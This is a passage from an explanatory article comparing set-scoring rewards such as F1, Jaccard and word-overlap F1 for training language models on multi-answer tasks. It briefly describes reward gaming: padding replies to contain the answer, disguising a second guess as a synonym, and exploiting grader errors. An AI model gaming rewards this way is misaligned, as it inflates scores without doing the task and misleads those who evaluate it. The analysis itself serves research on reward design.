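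The results might be weaker elsewhere, for two reasons. He and colleagues kept only the roughly 70% of claims for which GPT-4o, given the relevant material, reproduced both the label and the exact evidence set, so their reference sets were unusually clean. Qwen's share of replies with both label and evidence correct also rose on SciFACT, from 23% to 39%, but the 39% is an average of 90% for claims that lacked enough information, where the evidence requirement was looser, and between 11% and 15% for the others.

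### Word-overlap F1 is a different score

Papers on search models often use an "F1 reward" that compares words instead of whole answers. *DeepResearcher* (2025) and *ZeroSearch* (2025) are early examples. As in set F1, the score is twice the number of shared items divided by the total number of items in the reply and the reference. But here the items are the words of a single answer, and a reply can share words with the reference and still be wrong.

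Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, collected cases where this score goes wrong.

| Reference answer | Reply | Right? | Word-overlap F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June 1943 | June 3, 1943 | No | 0.67 |
| Lauren McGraw Wagner | Laurel McGraw Wagner | No | 0.67 |
| 2 | Second | Yes | 0 |
| the Trojan side | Trojans | Yes | 0 |

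The same would happen with lists of diagnoses. If the correct answer is "acute appendicitis", the answer "acute bronchitis" gets half credit because it shares the word "acute", while set F1 over whole answers gives it no credit.

Exact match doesn't reward wrong dates, but studies disagree about whether it trains better models. *R1-Searcher* (2025) got its best results with word-overlap F1 and its worst with exact match. Rewarding any reply that contained the reference answer led to long replies padded with irrelevant material. *ZeroSearch* attributes similar padding to exact match, but a padded reply isn't an exact match, so its reward probably also accepted replies that contained the answer.

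Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, found the opposite. Their models did worse when word-overlap F1 was the reward, even when it was also the test measure (for the larger model, 0.471 against 0.496). During training, the model increasingly gave no answer. Subtracting 0.1 from the reward for skipping the search and 0.1 for skipping the answer fixed this.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) then trained a much smaller model and again found that exact match was the worst reward. They also tried a version of the F1 reward that gives 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format. Both studies tested on the same seven question sets, and the figures below are the average share of exactly correct answers.

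| Study and model size | Exact match reward | Word-overlap F1 | Word-overlap F1 with extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 0.422 | 0.391 | 0.429 |
| Xu and colleagues, 3 billion | 0.297 | 0.288 | 0.321 |
| Jayadas and colleagues, 0.8 billion | 0.271 | 0.305 | 0.307 |

The extra terms differ in form, but each gives a wrong answer a higher reward than no answer. Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse to plain F1 giving zero for both. Exact match also gives zero for both, but the exact-match runs with the same prompt did not collapse, so the explanation is incomplete. They also never added the penalties to exact match, so it is unclear how much of the final advantage comes from F1.

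Jayadas and colleagues suspect that exact match failed because most groups of five replies contained no exact match, so the model learned nothing from them. They did not record how often this happened. Their result comes from three runs per reward, compared at 180 training steps. In the longest run, exact match later caught up with one of the two F1 versions. Much of the exact-match model's deficit seems to come from failing to finish. On multi-step questions, 22.8% of its attempts ended without an answer, compared with 12.7% with plain F1 and 5.0% with the extra term.

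A language model that judges meaning can replace both string comparisons. Wan and colleagues got much better results when they trained with one as the grader than when they used word-overlap F1. A larger, related model graded the final tests. This might favour a model trained on the smaller grader's judgments, but the researchers checked 100 of the test verdicts by hand and found strong agreement. The two graders agreed on 97.6% of 1,176 answers.

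Word-overlap F1 does less harm as a test measure than as a training reward. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that a model grader gave higher scores overall but showed the same trend. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) also found no systematic difference in how the two measures ranked its models, though the grader's averages were too close (3.22 to 3.39 on a five-point scale) for the ranking to mean much. Scores that are too high or too low can partly cancel out in a test when they affect every model, but a model can learn to exploit these errors in training. *SearchGym* (2026) nonetheless trains on word-overlap F1 and tests with a model grader.

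### Empty sets and repeated answers

If the model lists nothing, precision is undefined (0/0). The formulas for F1 and Jaccard still give 0 if the reference set isn't empty, and Kang and colleagues define the product as 0 in this case. An empty list then scores the same as a wrong one, so a model loses nothing by guessing.

The reference set can be empty too, as when a video contains nothing harmful. If the model correctly lists nothing, every formula except exact match gives 0/0, and the programmer has to choose a value. *M³Exam* (2026), which scores word overlap, uses 1 when both sides are empty and 0 when only one is. The same rule makes sense for answer sets, because returning 0 in both cases would not reward the model for leaving a harmless video unlabelled. Even with this rule, a reply with one false label scores 0, the same as a reply with ten, so when every reply in a group contains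 false labels, the reward does not favour shorter lists.

Repeated answers can inflate the score if a program counts list entries without removing duplicates. For a question with three correct answers, including Barcelona, "Barcelona, Barcelona, Barcelona" would get three hits out of three and a perfect F1. Removing duplicates first leaves one hit, a recall of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.50.

Scoring needs a separate rule for synonyms. Under A2Search's rule, an extra name lowers precision, but BioASQ, a biomedical question-answering competition, is more lenient. According to *Cost-Pragmatic Quality Gating and Selection-Fusion Multi-Model Combiners for BioASQ* (2026), each item in a list may include several synonyms, and any of them can produce the hit, with no penalty for those that don't match. This is reasonable for a competition, but in training, a model could learn to present a second guess as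 a synonym of the first.

### How exams score "select all that apply"

Teachers have faced the same choice of formula for decades and have not agreed on one. *Defining a Partial Credit Scoring Model for Multiple Response Test Items* notes that there is still no standard way to score partly correct answers. A survey of German dental schools, *Use of Multiple-Choice Items in Summative Examinations*, also found no common method, and none of the schools gave negative marks.

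The choice of scoring method makes a large difference to the marks. In *Use of Multiple-Select Multiple-Choice Items in a Dental Undergraduate Curriculum*, Kanzow, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) collected 41 scoring methods and applied them to the same past exam answers. For questions that asked students to pick a stated number of correct options, the average mark ranged from 0.50 to 0.98 depending on the method. All-or-nothing scoring gave 0.75, and equal credit for each correctly judged option gave 0.90.

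Equal credit per option is generous because students also earn credit for wrong options they leave blank. With five options, two of them correct, a student who picks one right and one wrong has judged three of the five correctly and gets 0.60. Set F1 would give 0.50 and Jaccard 0.33. The method does not work for open questions, where there is no limit to the number of wrong answers a model could leave out.

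Plus/minus scoring does carry over. Williams and Betts (2025), in *Future Enhancement*, describe it for a Canadian nursing exam: each correct selection adds a point, each incorrect one subtracts a point, and a negative total becomes 0. For the Messi question, the two-club reply would get 2 points out of 3, the five-club reply 1 and the four-club reply 0. This penalizes wrong entries much more than Jaccard does, which puts the five-club reply only slightly behind the two-club reply. As a training reward, it would also produce many ties, because every reply with at least as many wrong entries as right ones gets 0.

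## How many answers each reward pays for

The model has to choose how many answers to list without knowing which are correct. Training raises the average reward, so it pushes the model towards the length with the highest average score across the answers that could turn out to be correct. That length depends heavily on the formula. For the same patient, the best length is one diagnosis under Jaccard and four under recall.

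### One true answer and four candidates

Suppose the earlier patient with fever and pain in the lower right abdomen now has four possible diagnoses: 40% of such patients have appendicitis, 30% a kidney stone, 20% a urinary infection and 10% a bowel infection. Exactly one diagnosis is true, and the model assigns each the correct probability. The best list of any given length contains the most probable diagnoses, so only four lists are worth comparing.

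The reference set contains only the true diagnosis, so a list of *a* diagnoses that includes it gets an F1 of 2/(*a* + 1) and a Jaccard score of 1/*a*. A list that leaves it out gets 0. The expected reward is the score for including the true diagnosis multiplied by the probability of including it. A list of two diagnoses includes the true one 70% of the time, so its expected F1 is 0.70 × 2/3 = 0.47.

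| Diagnoses listed | Recall | F2 | F1 | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | **0.40** | **0.40** |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.58 | **0.47** | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.90 | **0.64** | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 4 | **1.00** | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Expected recall is highest when the model lists all four diagnoses, expected F2 when it lists three, expected F1 when it lists two, and expected Jaccard when it lists one. The product of precision and recall equals Jaccard here, because recall is 1 whenever the list includes the correct diagnosis.

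The F1 values are close together, and GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, but the two-diagnosis list still has the highest average advantage. In a group with one list of each length, the average advantages over many such patients are −0.10, +0.12, +0.07 and −0.09 for lists of one, two, three and four diagnoses.

A second answer lowers F1 from 1 to 2/3 when the first answer is right, and raises it from 0 to 2/3 when the second is. If p₁ and p₂ are the two probabilities, the longer list is better when

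2/3 × (p₁ + p₂) > p₁, which simplifies to p₂ > p₁ / 2

The kidney stone has a probability of 30%, above the 20% threshold, so it belongs on the list. *Learning Nondeterministic Classifiers* (del Coz, Díez and Bahamonde, 2009) gives the general rule. With s answers already on the list, adding another raises the expected reward if (s + 1) times its probability exceeds the total probability of those s answers. The urinary infection fails this test because 3 × 0.20 is 0.60, which is less than 0.70. The paper also proves that once a candidate fails, every less probable one fails too, so the search can stop there. For F-beta, β² replaces the 1 in s + 1, so under F2 a second answer only needs more than a fifth of the first one's probability.

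Under Jaccard, adding a second answer raises the expected score only if it is more probable than the first, so it never helps when the first is the most probable. *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification* (Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues, 2019) proves more generally that if a score gives a hit in a list of s answers no more than 1/s, a single answer is always at least as good as any longer list. In the paper's example, ten classes each have a probability of 0.10, and naming one class or all ten gives the same expected score of 0.10 under the 1/s formula. F1 would give the full list 0.18.

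In the earlier version of the patient example, the chance of appendicitis is 60% and the chance of a kidney stone is 40%. These are the same odds as in the question about cities in Georgia, so F1 gives a higher expected reward for naming both diseases, while Jaccard gives a higher one for naming only appendicitis. Jaccard therefore won't help a trainer who switches to a set score to get the model to mention the kidney stone.

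### When the second answer may also be right

The patient's second diagnosis is a hedge that is right only if the first is wrong, but a second statute can apply alongside the first. Suppose a model assigns probability 1 to section 302 (murder) applying to a killing and probability q to section 147 (rioting) also applying.

| Answer set | Only 302 applies | Both apply |
|---|---|---|
| 302 | F1 = 1 | F1 = 2/3 |
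| 302 and 147 | F1 = 2/3 | F1 = 1 |

The two rows have the same values in reverse order, so naming both sections gives a higher expected reward only when q is above 1/2. Jaccard and the product have 1/2 in place of 2/3, which keeps the break-even point at 1/2. F2 lowers it to 27%.

Under F1, a kidney stone with a 30% chance of being correct belongs on the list, but a rioting charge with the same chance does not. The kidney stone is a hedge, which can earn credit when the reply would otherwise get nothing, while the charge is an extra statute, which can only improve a reply that already scores well. Jaccard requires a higher probability than F1 to include a hedge, but the same probability to include an extra statute.

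### When the model knows nothing

Suppose that three of ten candidate statutes apply and the model can only pick among them at random. Each statute has a 30% chance of being right, so precision averages 0.30 however long the list is. Average recall rises with each statute added, so the expected reward is highest when the model lists all ten.

| Statutes listed | Expected F1 | Expected Jaccard | Expected product |
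|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The algebra is simplest for F1. With N candidates, r of them right, a list of a entries has a × r/N hits on average, and its expected F1 is

(2r/N) × a / (a + r)

The fraction a/(a + r) grows with a, so the longest list always has the highest expected F1. For the product, the expected value is 1/N plus (a − 1)(r − 1) / (N(N − 1)), which also grows with a if at least two answers are right. Under Jaccard, a longer list leaves out fewer right answers, so its entries make up a larger share of the answers that are listed or right, and the expected score also rises. With exactly one right answer, Jaccard and the product give every length the same expected score, 1/N, while expected F1 is still highest for the full list.

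This pressure exists even though each formula penalizes wrong entries, because each additional wrong guess lowers the score by less than the one before. It is strongest where the reference set is a large share of a fixed list of possible answers. DDXPlus has 49 diseases, and the reference set for the man who was coughing up blood contains nine of them. The model's reply to his case named three diseases, two of them correct, and scores 0.33 under F1, 0.20 under Jaccard and 0.15 under the product. A reply that named all 49 diseases would score 0.31, 0.18 and 0.18, so the product would reward it more than the model's short, mostly correct reply.

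Open questions don't supply options, and the model has to generate its own candidates. These usually become less plausible as it goes on, so the list ends sooner than it would if the options were given.

### One F1 for a whole batch

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved much the same result for a program that decides which documents should get a label. If the program gives every document the same probability of deserving the label, it maximises expected F1 by labelling all of them, however rare the label is.

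They also found a cut-off for programs whose predictions are informative. If the probabilities are accurate, the program should say yes to every item whose probability is at least half the best achievable F1. F1 can't exceed 1, so the cut-off never exceeds 1/2. The rule for the patient is a special case. One diagnosis has an expected F1 of 0.40, and the kidney stone's probability is above half of that (0.20), so it is worth adding. Two diagnoses have an expected F1 of 0.47, and the urinary infection's probability is below half of that (0.23), so it is not worth adding.

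However, their F1 pools the hits and mistakes from many items into a single score, so the right decision about one item depends on the others. In their example, an item with probability 0.10 gets a yes if it is the most probable in its batch. If the batch also holds many items at 0.50, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the cut-off is 1/3, so the same item gets a no.

The same thing would happen to the patient if a hospital pooled its F1 over thousands of patients, half with his symptoms and half with another complaint.

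| The other patients | Best pooled F1 | Diagnoses for this patient |
|---|---|---|
| Have an obvious disease that the model always names | 0.70 | 1 |
| Have the same four possible diagnoses | 0.47 | 2 |
| Have ten equally likely diagnoses | 0.36 | 3 |

In the last row, the best policy gives an empty list to the patients with ten possible diagnoses, because none of their candidates reaches the threshold of 0.18. Under F1 per question, the best policy would list all ten diagnoses for these patients, and it would list two for the patient with fever whatever the other patients had.

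The trainer scores replies one at a time, so the reward has to use F1 per question. Pooled F1 favors lists of a different length, so if the model is later tested with it, a lower score may reflect that mismatch rather than worse knowledge.

Averaging by label can also lead a program to apply rare labels far too often. Lipton and colleagues saw this when they assigned 26,853 subject headings to biomedical articles, computing F1 separately for each heading and averaging the results. The program had so little information about "Platypus" that its best F1 for that heading was below 0.0005, and the cut-off for applying it fell to about 0.0002. As a result, the program applied "Platypus" and several other rare headings to more than a third of the test articles. Pooling all the headings into one score avoided this problem.

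### Setting the price directly

F1 was designed for grading searches, so its penalty for an extra answer is a by-product. Statisticians who study set-valued classification choose that penalty deliberately. Each case in their problems has one true class, as the patient's does. *Set-valued classification* (2021), an overview of the field, describes the basic conflict as one between the size of the set and the risk of leaving out the true class.

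Utility-discounted accuracy gives 0 for a miss and less credit for a hit as the list gets longer. Mortier and colleagues describe a common form, δ/s − γ/s², where s is the length of the list and δ and γ are constants. With δ = 1.6 and γ = 0.6, a hit in a list of two earns 0.65, slightly less than under F1. With δ = 2.2 and γ = 1.2, it earns 0.80. They also propose a version for cases where long lists are tolerable. Its simplest form deducts the same amount for each extra answer. In the last row below, a list of all four answers earns half credit.

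| Credit for a hit | 1 diagnosis | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6/s − 0.6/s² | 0.40 | **0.46** | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| 2.2/s − 1.2/s² | 0.40 | **0.56** | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| 1 − (s − 1)/6 | 0.40 | 0.58 | **0.60** | 0.50 |

Two diagnoses score best in both of the first two rows, but the second answer must be at least 54% as probable as the first under the reward in row one, and only 25% as probable under the reward in row two. *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (2026), for example, still uses these scores. Optimising them takes little compute, since a program only has to sort the candidates by probability and compare one list of each length.

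Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, object that the weights in such scores have no direct practical meaning and are hard to choose. They start from an error rate that the user can accept and look for the smallest average list that respects it. The solution is to list every answer whose probability exceeds a fixed cut-off, the same for every question. If all patients had the four possible diagnoses above, a tolerated error rate of 30% would give lists of two, and a rate of 10% lists of three. (Conformal prediction also works with cut-offs.)

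A trainer could get the same behaviour from a reward of 1 for a hit minus a fixed penalty for each entry. Adding an entry raises the expected reward exactly when its probability exceeds the penalty. With a penalty of 0.25, the model lists two diagnoses for the patient, and with 0.15 it lists three.

F1 and a fixed charge per entry favor very different lists on hard questions. For a patient with ten equally likely diagnoses, F1 rewards listing all ten, while a charge of 0.15 per entry favors an empty list, because each diagnosis has only a 0.1 chance of being right. Sadinle and colleagues also encountered empty lists, and suggest either filling in the most probable answer or gradually lowering the cut-offs until no list is empty. F1 suits users who want a long list when the model is uncertain, while a fixed charge suits those who want to see only candidates that are individually worth checking.

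### What the A2Search reward pays for

The reward in *A²Search* has three cases:

- 0 if the reply breaks the required format
- 0.1 if the format is right but no answer matches
- 1 − α(1 − F1) if at least one answer matches

The constant α sets how much reward an imperfect list loses. At α = 1, the reward in the last case is the F1 score. At α = 0.4, the value used for the final models, any list with at least one correct answer earns at least 0.6, however many wrong answers it contains. The table applies the reward to the patient with four possible diagnoses. A second answer is worth adding only if its probability exceeds the fraction of the first answer's probability given in the last row.

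| Diagnoses listed | α = 1 | α = 0.8 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 2 | **0.50** | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.46 | **0.55** | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.52 | **0.76** | **0.88** |
| Needed for a second answer | 59% | 42% | 17% | 8% |

Even at α = 1, the reward differs slightly from F1 because it gives 0.1 for a miss. This reduces the penalty for missing, so adding a second answer as a hedge is worthwhile only if it is more than 59% as probable as the first, compared with 50% under F1.

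When Zhang and colleagues tried different values of α, the model listed many answers at 0.2, a moderate number at 0.4 and about one at 0.8. The lists got shorter as α rose, as in the table, but their lengths don't match the table, where the reward favors listing all four diagnoses at α = 0.4 and three at α = 0.8.

The final 7-billion-parameter model, trained at 0.4, averaged 1.51 answers per question over eight benchmarks and gave one answer to 75.1% of questions. The 3-billion model averaged 1.23. The instructions asked for at most three different answers, which rules out the patient's fourth diagnosis but doesn't explain why most replies stopped at one. The reward didn't enforce the limit, and the larger model exceeded it on 4.4% of questions. Those lists must have held nearly seven answers each for the average to reach 1.51.

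Zhang and colleagues attribute the single answers at α = 0.8 to the penalty for wrong entries and to the training data, where most questions have one accepted answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because the patient also has only one true diagnosis, yet a longer list still has a higher expected reward. The best length depends on how sure the model is. If the model has found good evidence and is 90% sure of its first answer, then at α = 0.4 a second answer needs a probability of about 16% to be worth adding, and only 10% is left. Many of the benchmark questions may be like this after a few searches. The model also went through its training questions four times and may have remembered some of the answers, which would have made hedging less useful in training than it is on new questions.

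The threshold is higher for answers that could be right in addition to the first. If the model is sure of one answer, adding a second raises the expected reward only when the second is more likely than not to be in the reference set, whatever the value of α. Only 19% of the training questions had any alternative answer. At α = 0.4, when a question has two accepted answers, giving both instead of one raises the reward from 0.87 to 1, a small gain compared with the 0.9 difference between a perfect reply and a miss.

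The answer counts suggest that many of the extra answers are hedges. The larger model gave an average of 1.45 answers on AmbigQA, whose questions have 2.1 accepted answers on average, but 2.26 on MuSiQue, which accepts one answer per question. MuSiQue was also its hardest benchmark, with a set F1 of 30.1% against 48.1% on AmbigQA. Zhang and colleagues read the high count as sensitivity to ambiguity, and they estimate that MuSiQue has a larger share of ambiguous questions (19.7%) than the six other benchmarks they checked. But the model gave several answers to 47% of MuSiQue questions, while about 80% of the questions have no known alternative answer. A few very long lists also raise the MuSiQue average.

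It is still unclear whether A2Search hedges as much as its reward would justify. The model is often wrong, which suggests it could gain from offering second guesses more often. But a second guess helps only if it is plausible, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure the probabilities the model assigns to its candidate answers.

### Models that select too few

Without this kind of training, models tend to pick too few answers even when they are told that there are several. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models, nearly all from 2024 and early 2025, on 1,604 "select all that apply" questions about law, biomedicine, news and other subjects. Each question has 3 to 16 options, at least two of them correct, and the larger models were told that more than one was correct. The last column below gives the average number of options chosen minus the number of correct options.

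| Model | Exact match | Precision | Recall | Difference in count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 41.8% | 87.5% | 81.2% | −0.39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.5% | 85.5% | 85.7% | −0.04 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 35.9% | 80.3% | 85.1% | +0.18 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 28.2% | 84.6% | 72.4% | −0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.9% | 89.6% | 60.6% | −1.12 |
| Crowd workers | 17.9% | 60.6% | 54.4% | −0.60 |

The best model got the whole set right on 41.8% of questions, and no model chose the right number of options on more than 48%. Most models chose too few, though GPT-4.1 was close on average and Claude 3.5 Haiku chose slightly too many. The shortfall grew with the number of correct options. It averaged 1.71 options in biomedicine, where a typical question has between five and six correct answers, and 0.09 in news, where a typical question has two or three.

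Xu and colleagues suspect that the models learned this from training and tests with one correct answer per question. That is plausible, but the crowd workers also chose too few options, and a short list can be a sensible response to uncertainty. Suppose five options are correct, and a model assigns a probability of 1 to three of them and one in three to each of six others. Listing only the three certain options gives the highest expected F1 score, 0.75, and adding a fourth lowers it to 0.74. The model would then list two too few even without any bias towards single answers.

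A follow-up test with three of the models suggests that they have trouble judging how many options are correct. When the instructions gave the number of correct options for each question, the average exact-match rate rose from 33.0% to 54.0%. Precision barely changed (84.6% to 83.3%), and the average shortfall shrank only from 0.25 to 0.08 options, so most of the gain came from fitting the number of options chosen to each question, not from choosing more options overall. Giving the models the average number of correct options across the whole benchmark instead lowered the rate to 27.3%. Part of the 21-point gain came from having extra information, which would help any test-taker.

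Changing how the model is asked also helps. For small open models, Xu and colleagues first selected every option letter whose probability as the next word was above a cut-off. This works badly because the letters compete for the same probability, so a second correct option can look unlikely when the first is strong. Their alternative, Choice Funnel, takes the most probable option, removes it from the menu and asks again. After the first pick it adds "none of the above", and it stops when the model chooses that or puts more than 90% of its probability on one option. The exact-match rate of Phi-3 7B, a small Microsoft model, rose from 3.0% to 29.3%. Most of that gain came from no longer making the options compete, since asking the same model a separate yes-or-no question about each option reached 25.5%, though with more than twice the computation.

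## Training on statutes, protein functions and multi-select questions

In 2026, several groups trained models on tasks where the number of correct answers varies by question: identifying the statutes behind a conviction, identifying the functions of a protein, and answering multiple-choice questions with more than one correct option. Scores rose in every case, often by a lot. The published comparisons don't clearly show how much of the rise came from scoring answers as sets, because they either change several things at once or keep the set score unchanged.

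### Statutes and charges in Chinese criminal cases

Kang and colleagues, whose JPO reward multiplies precision by recall, trained small open models on Chinese criminal judgments from 2024 to 2026. Given the facts of a case, each model writes out the key facts, the statutory articles that apply, the charge and the sentence. They first trained the models on 239,515 cases with worked solutions, written by a larger model that was given the verdict, and then used reinforcement learning on 9,691 cases.

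Three quarters of the reward depends on the outcome: the format, the articles, the charges and the length of the sentence. The articles and the charges each get a score equal to precision times recall. The remaining quarter rewards replies that contain all four steps and whose steps are consistent with each other, for example when the cited article governs the charge.

The table shows what each addition did for Qwen2.5-3B. The scores are set F1, averaged over cases.

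| Training | Article F1 | Charge F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.451 | 0.382 |
| Worked solutions | 0.873 | 0.847 |
| + reinforcement learning on the outcome only | 0.896 | 0.869 |
| + more weight on words the model was unsure of | 0.900 | 0.875 |
| + rewards for complete and consistent steps | 0.919 | 0.908 |
| + more weight on legally consistent steps (full JPO) | 0.929 | 0.921 |

The worked solutions account for most of the improvement. Rewarding the outcome adds 0.023 to article F1 and 0.022 to charge F1. The later additions, which don't change the set scores, add more (0.033 and 0.052). No run replaced the product with another formula, so the 0.023 gain doesn't measure the effect of the set score.

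The closest thing to a test is a run that cut the weight of the outcome reward from 0.75 to 0.33. Article F1 fell from 0.929 to 0.904 and charge F1 from 0.921 to 0.893. But the run also raised the weight of the other parts of the reward, and the outcome reward covers format and sentence length as well as the sets of articles and charges.

A set score also adds little on this data. Cases average 1.04 articles and 1.02 charges, so at most about 4% of cases can have a second article. When only one article is correct, the product gives 1 to a reply that names it alone, 1/2 to a reply that adds another article, and 0 to a reply that misses it. If the reply names a single article, this is the same as the ordinary 1-or-0 reward.

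One published case shows how the reference sets stay small. A man pushed his neighbour in a quarrel over drainage pipes and broke the neighbour's leg. The reference set contains only article 234, intentional injury. The model's reasoning also relied on article 67, which allows a lighter sentence for offenders who turn themselves in, but its final answer left that article out and got full marks. Including it would have halved the article score.

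Kang and colleagues also collected 1,000 cases with several charges each, which are a better test of answer sets. Without further training, a 7-billion-parameter JPO model scored a charge F1 of 0.836 on them, against 0.774 for a version trained only on worked solutions. A reply that names one charge when two or more are correct can score at most 0.67. The JPO model must therefore have named several charges in at least half of these cases, even though almost none of its training cases had more than one.

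Still, a missing secondary article is the most common of JPO's remaining errors, at 27.5%. The reward may contribute to this by favoring omission when the model is unsure. Under the product, adding a second article to a correct first one raises the expected reward only if the second is more likely than not to apply, and second articles are rare in the training data.

Comparisons with other systems are inconclusive. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger general model with no training on this dataset, reached an article F1 of 0.924, almost the same as the trained 3-billion-parameter model's. Kang and colleagues also report a lead of about seven points over the best earlier system on CAIL2018, an older benchmark. They say they averaged F1 by label for this comparison, as the earlier systems did, instead of by case. But the scores they give match their by-case scores to three decimals, which would be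 a strange coincidence, so the size of the lead is doubtful.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a larger project in *LegalOne*, where it is even harder to tell what any one reward contributed. They continued pretraining general models on about 100 billion tokens (word fragments), 60% of them from legal texts, and then trained them on worked solutions. Finally, they used reinforcement learning in five stages, moving from recalling the law to applying it. The resulting models beat much larger general models on average across Chinese legal tasks, but that comparison measures the combined effect of all the training.

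### Proteins with dozens of correct terms

Answer sets are much larger in biology. In the dataset that Fesser and colleagues adapted, a test protein has about 27 correct Gene Ontology terms on average, counting the broader terms that its specific functions imply. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to predict these terms from a numerical representation of the protein, its species and its known structural domains. The reward is set F1 after ontology propagation, which is also the test score.

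The table gives that score for proteins from familiar species and from two species that the researchers held out of training.

| Training | 1.7B, familiar | 1.7B, new species | 4B, familiar | 4B, new species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions, 4 passes | 0.357 | 0.278 | 0.368 | 0.340 |
| + reinforcement learning, 1 pass | 0.648 | 0.592 | 0.697 | 0.682 |
| 2 passes | 0.776 | 0.710 | 0.870 | 0.893 |
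| 4 passes | 0.797 | 0.734 | 0.930 | 0.956 |
| 8 passes | 0.805 | 0.738 | 0.899 | 0.909 |

For the larger model, F1 on new species rose from 0.340 to 0.956. (The gain between the first and the best reinforcement learning checkpoint is roughly 0.08 in the paper's text but 0.27 in its table.) More training on worked solutions would not have had the same effect, since with those alone the score on new species peaked at 0.364 after two passes and fell to 0.291 after 32.

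Fesser and colleagues also divided a fixed total of 20,000 examples between training on worked solutions and reinforcement learning. The F1 on new species was 0.318 when all the examples went to worked solutions, 0.795 when all went to reinforcement learning, and 0.969 with the best split, which was 20% worked solutions and 80% reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning with this reward produced most of the improvement. The protein experiments used only one reward, so it is unknown whether another would have done as well.

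The scores are so high that the set-up probably explains part of them. The example prompt contains a list of candidate terms, so the model can start by editing that list instead of producing its own. Learning the right format may also have helped. The example answer is a sentence of prose without term codes, and the grader can only count terms it can extract. In a related task about drug targets, the grader could read a final answer in 79% of the smaller model's replies before reinforcement learning and in all of them after one pass. There is no such count for proteins.

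Reinforcement learning can also improve performance on unfamiliar material without set rewards. On the drug-target task, where each question has one right answer, the 4-billion-parameter model's best score on an unfamiliar disease rose from 0.627 with worked solutions to 0.745 with reinforcement learning. On a similar task about disease pathways, it rose from 0.755 to 0.838.

### A reward that peaks and then falls

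In several of the protein runs, reward peaked partway through and then declined, so Fesser and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best average reward over 50 steps. More data did not prevent the decline. In single-pass runs with a stronger penalty for departing from the starting model, F1 on new species fell from 0.956 with 4,000 examples to 0.884 with 20,000.

The fall in reward more likely comes from the optimisation than from reward hacking, a common worry about long training. A model that hacks its reward raises it without getting better at the task, so hacking can't explain a fall.

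One possible cause is the group size, since each update compares only two replies about a single protein. Subtracting their average reward and dividing by the standard deviation turns any two different rewards into the same pair of advantages, equal in size and opposite in sign. A reply that scores 0.95 is reinforced as strongly when the other scores 0.94 as when it scores 0.20. Late in training, when most replies are good, many updates would be based on trivial differences.

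By the same arithmetic, choosing between F1 and Jaccard makes no difference here. Both scores rank replies in the same order, and only the order matters when each update uses two replies.

### Protein functions from structure

*Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores on a different protein test. Its model, SciReasoner, takes in a protein's three-dimensional shape as a string of symbols and writes out its reasoning before naming the protein's functions. The test score is Fmax, the highest F1 at any single confidence cut-off.

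SciReasoner averaged 0.59 over the three branches of the Gene Ontology. BLAST, which copies functions from proteins with similar sequences, reached 0.55, and GPT-5.5 reached 0.31. The lead was largest for proteins unlike any in the training data. On terms for where in the cell such a protein is found, SciReasoner scored 0.55, against 0.42 for the protein model ESM2 and 0.34 for BLAST. (The paper's headline improvement "from 0.42 to 0.55" is this comparison with ESM2, not a before-and-after result.)

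Reinforcement learning on the protein task alone raised the score of the model's first answer from 0.48 to 0.52. The score reached 0.59 after Tang and colleagues trained a single model on reasoning pooled from specialist models in several sciences, with another round of reinforcement learning. The gain of 0.04 is much smaller than the rise from 0.34 to 0.96 in the other study, which is another reason to suspect that much of the earlier task was easy.

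During training, SciReasoner's reward levelled off at about 0.9 in all three branches, while its test scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.66. The rewards and test scores come from different proteins and may be on different scales, but a training reward of 0.9 did not mean that the model would get 90% of a new protein's functions right.

### Select all that apply

Multiple-choice questions avoid some of these difficulties, because the options are fixed and the grader only has to compare letters. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware Reshaping of Reinforcement Signals for Multi-Answer Reasoning*, trained models on questions with four options. In one, a boy jumps into a pond to chase some ducks, and the question is what happened after he left the pond. Options A (he dried off), B (he went home) and C (his mother gave him a bath) are plausible, but D (his mother suffered the same fate) is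 not.

Under their method, EARS, an exact answer set earns 1, an incomplete set with no wrong option earns −0.5, and anything else earns −1. For the boy in the pond, this rule and set F1 compare as follows.

| Answer | EARS rule | Set F1 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 |
| A, B, C, D | −1 | 0.86 |
| A, B | −0.5 | 0.80 |
| A | −0.5 | 0.50 |
| A, D | −1 | 0.40 |
| Nothing | −0.5 | 0 |
| D | −1 | 0 |

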